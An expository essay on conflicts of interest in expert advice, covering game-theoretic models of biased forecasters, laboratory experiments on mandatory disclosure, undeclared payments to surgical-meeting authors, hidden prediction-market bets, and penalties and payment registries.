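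In a simple example, analysts forecast whether a company will meet its target, and the probabilities they assign are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Three quarters of them want investors to share their belief, and one quarter want investors to be as optimistic as possible. If investors believed every number, the second group would always report 1. Investors would learn to distrust 1, and the second group would switch to the highest number investors still believed. This would continue until investors interpreted every report above 2/3 the same way, roughly as "buy".

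Half of the analysts who say "buy" are then honest, with beliefs above 2/3 that average 5/6. The other half would say it whatever they believed, and their beliefs average 1/2. Investors therefore take "buy" to mean a 2/3 chance of success, and even an honest analyst who is certain of success cannot persuade them that the chance is higher. An honest analyst who believes the chance is 0.3 can say so and investors will believe her, because nobody who wanted to talk up the shares would choose such a low number.

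Morgan and Stocken find that broad categories of the kind brokerages use can arise from this distrust. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, found that real analysts' recommendations were more favourable where their employer had larger conflicts of interest. Hefei Wang found that the recommendations of analysts whose firms had underwritten a company's shares differed from those of other analysts only in the "Strong Buy" category. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that large institutional traders take analysts' incentives into account.

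Disclosure would help in the example, because investors could believe the honest analysts and ignore the others. But *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarász, 2008) shows that revealing an adviser's bias can leave both the adviser and the person advised worse off. Suppose half of the mayor's advisers want his estimate of the chance of rain to be 25 percentage points higher than their own, and the other half want it 25 points lower. The advisers' beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, they receive no fee, and they can say only "likely" or "unlikely".

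If the mayor knows that his adviser wants a higher estimate, he learns nothing from her, because she will always say "likely". If he expected her to say it whenever her belief was above 0.4, she would do better with a cutoff of 0.2. If he expected a cutoff of 0.2, she would lower it to 0.1, and so on until she said "likely" whatever she believed.

An adviser's advice becomes useful if the person she advises doesn't know whether she wants a higher or lower estimate. An adviser who wants a higher estimate says "likely" when her belief is above 0.25, and one who wants a lower estimate says it when hers is above 0.75. He reads "likely" as 0.69 and "unlikely" as 0.31. The two exaggerations offset each other, so he has no reason to keep revising both readings in the same direction. His average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.048, and the advisers also get estimates closer to the ones they want.

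The result depends on the advisers' interests. According to *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022), the standard version of Li and Madarász's model requires that the listener not know the direction of the bias and that the bias not be too large. The first condition fails if a mayor knows that every forecaster in town is friendly with the hall's owner.

Li and Liu study experts who can withhold information but can't lie about it, perhaps because the penalties for lying are severe. Some of these experts know nothing and have to stay silent. Suppose half are informed, and the expert wants the estimate to be 10 points higher than the truth. A listener who knows about this bias takes her silence as a sign of bad news and lowers his estimate from 0.50 to 0.48, which is a mistake whenever she is silent because she knows nothing. The harm here is small, and Li and Liu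 find that disclosure helps if experts are always informed. They also find that experts prefer to hide their bias, so a listener who wants disclosure has to require it.

### Advisers who disclose in the laboratory

All these models assume that listeners draw the right conclusion from a disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether they do. They had 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University estimate the value of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The people they advised saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away.

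Recipients could earn up to $5 for an accurate estimate. One group of advisers were paid on the same terms. The other advisers earned more the further the recipient's estimate exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. For some of these advisers, the recipient saw a note in large type on the advice form describing how the adviser was paid. The table gives averages for each group.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
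|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Recipient's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of recipient's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Recipient's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Recipients who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4. The recipients' average estimate was almost exactly the true average of $18.16, yet their errors on individual jars were larger. They also earned less, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the larger errors because the difference in pay narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

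Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the recipient to discount her advice may exaggerate more to compensate. She may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. They tested both explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Recipients may discount too little because a number stays in their minds even when they distrust it. In another experiment, which Cain describes in his dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer in a particular direction. The figure strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

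The jar experiment was flawed because even advisers with no conflict guessed too low. Inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, so a recipient who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000. Those with a conflict suggested $236,137 if they did not disclose it and $255,394 if they had to write out the disclosure by hand.

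In a direct replication of the house-price experiment, advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed the conflict. There was little or no sign that disclosure made recipients' estimates higher or less accurate, but in the combined data from the two experiments, recipients earned less with disclosure.

The 2005 paper did not claim that disclosure always helps advisers and hurts recipients, as a passage reprinted by Decision Science News shows. In its experiments, recipients had little other information and no way to walk away or punish a bad adviser. Church and Kuang (2009) introduced these options in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*. Their investors chose how much to put into a risky asset, and advisers could profit only if the investor bought some of it. In some groups, investors could also pay to have a bad adviser punished.

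When investors could choose not to invest, disclosure did not make the advice more biased, but it did not reduce the bias enough either. Disclosure combined with punishment reduced the bias markedly, and investors' estimates became more accurate. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary if advisers compete for clients.

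Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable results carry over to ordinary life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient whose doctor discloses a consulting fee can't be so sure, because the doctor may sincerely believe in the drug.

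### How many payments go undeclared

In these experiments, the disclosures were always true. Outside the laboratory, researchers can check a declaration only if someone else has recorded the payments. In the United States, companies must report what they pay doctors, and a government agency publishes the figures in a database called Open Payments.

*Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* compares this database with what authors declared at a surgical society's meetings in 2023 and 2024. Of the 683 authors, 165 had received payments that met the study's definition of significant, and about half of those (82) had declared nothing.

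The study instead reports that 12 per cent of authors had significant undeclared payments, because it divides the 82 by all 683 authors. Both figures are correct, but most of the 683 had no significant payment to declare. The figure of one half is the share of authors with such payments who left them out.

A listener needs a third figure, the share of authors declaring nothing who had in fact received significant payments. Of the 559 authors who declared nothing, 82 had received such payments (about 15 per cent). Among all 683 authors the share was 24 per cent, close to the quarter in the opening example. If every author with a significant payment inflated a forecast by 0.10, a listener should read 0.70 as 0.676 before seeing the author's declaration, and as 0.685 after learning that she had declared nothing. A blank declaration is therefore some, though not very strong, evidence of independence.

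*Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* gives similar shares for 296 authors, along with the amounts. Of 73 authors with significant payments, 37 had declared nothing. Those 37 had received $93,056 on average, compared with $116,447 for the authors who declared an interest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nineteen of the 73 had received more than $100,000, and the highest-paid had received over $868,000. The two studies may include some of the same authors, so the second may not independently confirm the first. Both had to leave out more than half of the authors at the meetings.

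Neither study shows how many authors meant to hide anything. A presenter might leave out a payment because she thinks it is unrelated to her talk or because a colleague prepared the slide. The company might also have recorded the payment wrongly. If the society asks only about relevant interests, its forms will not match a database that lists payments of every kind.

Some details suggest that authors were careless or confused. In the larger study, 40 authors declared interests too small for the study to count as significant, which people trying to hide their income would be unlikely to do. Another 37 declared an interest but left out at least one company that had paid them. They may have kept poor records, though an author could also name a harmless company to draw attention away from a more compromising one.

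The amounts suggest that the omissions were not honest forgetting, since $93,000 is hard to forget even if it arrived in many small payments. A better test of intent would be whether authors leave out a company more often when their talk is about one of its products. Honest forgetting should not depend on the topic, and authors who omit only irrelevant payments should leave out a company less often when they discuss its products.

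### Hidden bets

Payment records can't reveal a stake that the expert creates for herself. On a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Suppose an expert quietly buys twenty contracts that each pay $1 if a project succeeds, publishes her forecast, and then sells them. If each percentage point in her forecast moves the contract price by one cent, she gains 20 cents for every point she adds. The promoter paid her the same amount per point, so under the quadratic fee she again exaggerates by ten points.

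If she kept the tickets until the project ended, they would be like the farmer's hay, and she would have no reason to exaggerate if she were risk-neutral. The principal therefore needs to know what she owns and when she plans to sell it.

The bet can also undo a well-designed fee. *Stock recommendation of an analyst who trades on own account* (Ozerturk, 2007) models an analyst who can trade privately. Under any pay scheme the employer chooses, each possible report in effect gives the analyst a portfolio he can sell, so he issues the report whose portfolio has the highest market value, whatever his own research shows.

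A trader may also have a reason to move the market price itself, perhaps because a company will base a decision on it. Chen, Gao, Goldstein and Kash addressed this problem in a 2011 conference paper, *Market manipulation with outside incentives*. In the simplest setting, the market pays each trader for improving on the last forecast, as the decision market did. A trader with no outside stake then does best to move the price to match her belief, as *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains.

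Suppose the first trader believes 0.60, the market uses the quadratic fee, and a promoter will pay her $20 times the final price. A second trader has no information of his own, but he knows about the promoter. She moves the price to 0.70, and he moves it back to 0.60. The exaggeration costs her $1 and misleads nobody, but she would have been worse off reporting 0.60. He would still have subtracted 0.10, and the lower final price would have reduced her payment by $2.

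Uncertainty about the stake harms the market's forecast more than the stake itself does. The stake does not distort the final price here because the second trader is sure she has it. If he thought there was only a one in four chance that she had it, he would move the price to 0.675, which would be wrong whether she had it or not.

A trader who can influence the event has even more room to profit. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014), two people trade and then vote on the outcome. If the first person moves the price above one half, she does best by voting for the event, however the second person votes. If he is unlikely to trade, she sets a price that reflects the outcome she expects. If he is likely to trade, she instead sets a price that leaves him enough profit that he votes the same way, and they share the gains.

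### Prediction-market cases in 2025 and 2026

*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main US federal anti-fraud rule does not ban trading on private information as such. Such trading generally breaks the rule only if the trader obtained or used the information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. Traders can also be liable for influencing the event or making misleading statements that move the price, and an exchange may have stricter rules of its own. An expert can therefore legally hold a bet that gives her a strong reason to misreport.

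The best-documented cases involve people who allegedly knew the outcome, or who could influence it:

| Trader | Link to the event | Gain or amount staked | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gannon Ken Van Dyke, US Army | Allegedly helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro | Alleged profit of over $400,000 | Federal charges in April 2026; pleaded not guilty |
| Michele Spagnuolo, Google engineer | Allegedly had Google's unpublished search rankings | Alleged profit of about $1.2 million | Federal charges in May 2026 |
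| Matt Klein, candidate for Congress | Bet on his own primary | Staked under $100 | Settled with the exchange |
| Ezekiel Enriquez, candidate for Congress | Bet on his own primary | Staked under $100 | Settled with the exchange |
| Mark Moran, candidate for the Senate | Traded in two markets related to his candidacy | Not given | Acknowledged that the trades were improper but refused to settle |

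The federal allegations appear in Mondaq's *Insider Trading Meets Prediction Markets*, and CoinGeek's *Prediction markets under fire as insiders game the system* reports Van Dyke's plea. The government would have to prove these allegations in court. Their legal basis is also open to dispute, since Mondaq's *Emerging Federal Enforcement Priorities Signal Risk To Prediction Market Users* notes that it is not settled whether federal commodities law covers these contracts.

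The three candidates faced discipline from Kalshi, a private exchange, rather than from a court. Mondaq's *CFTC And Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets* describes the exchange's rule, which bars anyone with direct or indirect influence over an event from trading on it. Under this rule, Kalshi does not have to show that a candidate changed the result or knew anything secret.

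People who check or report outcomes can also bet on them. In September, Tupikova (2026) reported an accusation of this kind against an employee of an audit firm, in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*. Auditors help establish a company's figures, and a contract on the company's results might depend on those figures, so a bet could give an auditor a reason to misreport the outcome as well as the forecast. The accusation is about bets on clients and is not in itself evidence that anybody altered an audit.

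In these cases, people placed bets, or allegedly did, when the public would not have known about their interest. None of the cases involves a proven false forecast. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Bad Bets* (2026), the Maduro bets attracted regulators' attention because they were so unlikely to succeed without inside information. An expert who bought a few dozen tickets before shading a forecast would be much harder to notice.

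### Penalties, bans and payment records

If the mayor deducts any kickback that the forecaster declares, hiding a $4 kickback saves her $4. Suppose he detects one concealed kickback in ten. A penalty then costs her a tenth of its size on average, so it must be at least $40 to make concealment unprofitable. If he detected only one in a hundred, the penalty would have to be at least $400.

The chance of detection depends on both how often the mayor audits and how often an audit finds a hidden kickback. If he audits half of his forecasters and his auditors find a hidden kickback one time in five, he detects one in ten. The penalty must also cover everything the forecaster saves by making the false declaration. If one form covers ten forecasts and hiding the kickback saves $4 on each, the penalty has to be $400 when the chance of detection is one in ten. A forecaster who made an honest mistake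 would face the same penalty unless the mayor could tell the mistake from a deliberate lie.

Kalshi fined Klein $539.85 and Enriquez $784, and suspended both for five years. If a candidate stood to gain $100 from a bet, a $539.85 fine alone would deter him only if he expected at least a 19 per cent chance of being caught. The suspension and the embarrassment probably matter more to a politician. Church and Kuang's experiment supports the use of penalties, but it is weaker evidence for a system that rarely finds the offender, because the adviser was certain to be punished once investors had paid for the punishment.

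Public payment records make detection easier, but many are incomplete. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that national pharmaceutical associations run most of them and often let doctors opt out. In Britain, only about 55 per cent of the value that companies transfer is reported under individual names. The same review reports that doctors showed no statistically significant shift from brand-name to generic treatments after earlier state databases were introduced in America. Evidence is mixed on whether Open Payments, the federal database, has changed the payments themselves.

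A public record can also discourage people from volunteering information. In the experiment in *When Public Signals Backfire*, participants disclosed less when a public signal about what they knew was favourable. Those who received no disclosure moved their guesses towards the signal and could end up knowing less than they would have without it. An expert with a clean entry in a payment database might similarly feel less need to mention a payment that the database doesn't cover.

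A principal who bans outside interests does not have to estimate how large an expert's stake is or how it varies with the decision. He still has to detect violations, though, and he may lose the most knowledgeable experts. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, asks outside advisers to declare their financial interests but can grant waivers, and many of them also consult for the companies it regulates.

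Disclosure can prevent some conflicts of interest, as a ban would, when advisers can choose whether to have one. Medical Xpress (2014) describes experiments in which the prospect of disclosing a conflict encouraged advisers to avoid it. In a study of 248 people, advisers also avoided conflicts when disclosure was voluntary, and then told recipients that they had none. But Cain warns that people may arrange their affairs to avoid the technical conditions that trigger disclosure, even if that leaves them somewhat worse off. For example, a forecaster could have a kickback paid to her spouse if the disclosure form covers only her own income.

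In the coin-jar experiment, recipients earned $1.64 a round when the adviser was paid for accuracy and so had no conflict, and $1.25 when the adviser disclosed a conflict. Because everyone tended to guess too low, Cain also recalculated the payments using the values that advisers without a conflict had put on the jars. This widened the gap to $2.42 against $1.42.

Robertson, in *Biased Advice*, favours second opinions, although he says that we know little about which of the possible remedies work best. A second adviser helps most if she has no stake in the answer. The principal usually has to judge that from the adviser's own declaration, but at the surgical meetings, about one in seven authors who declared nothing had received significant payments.
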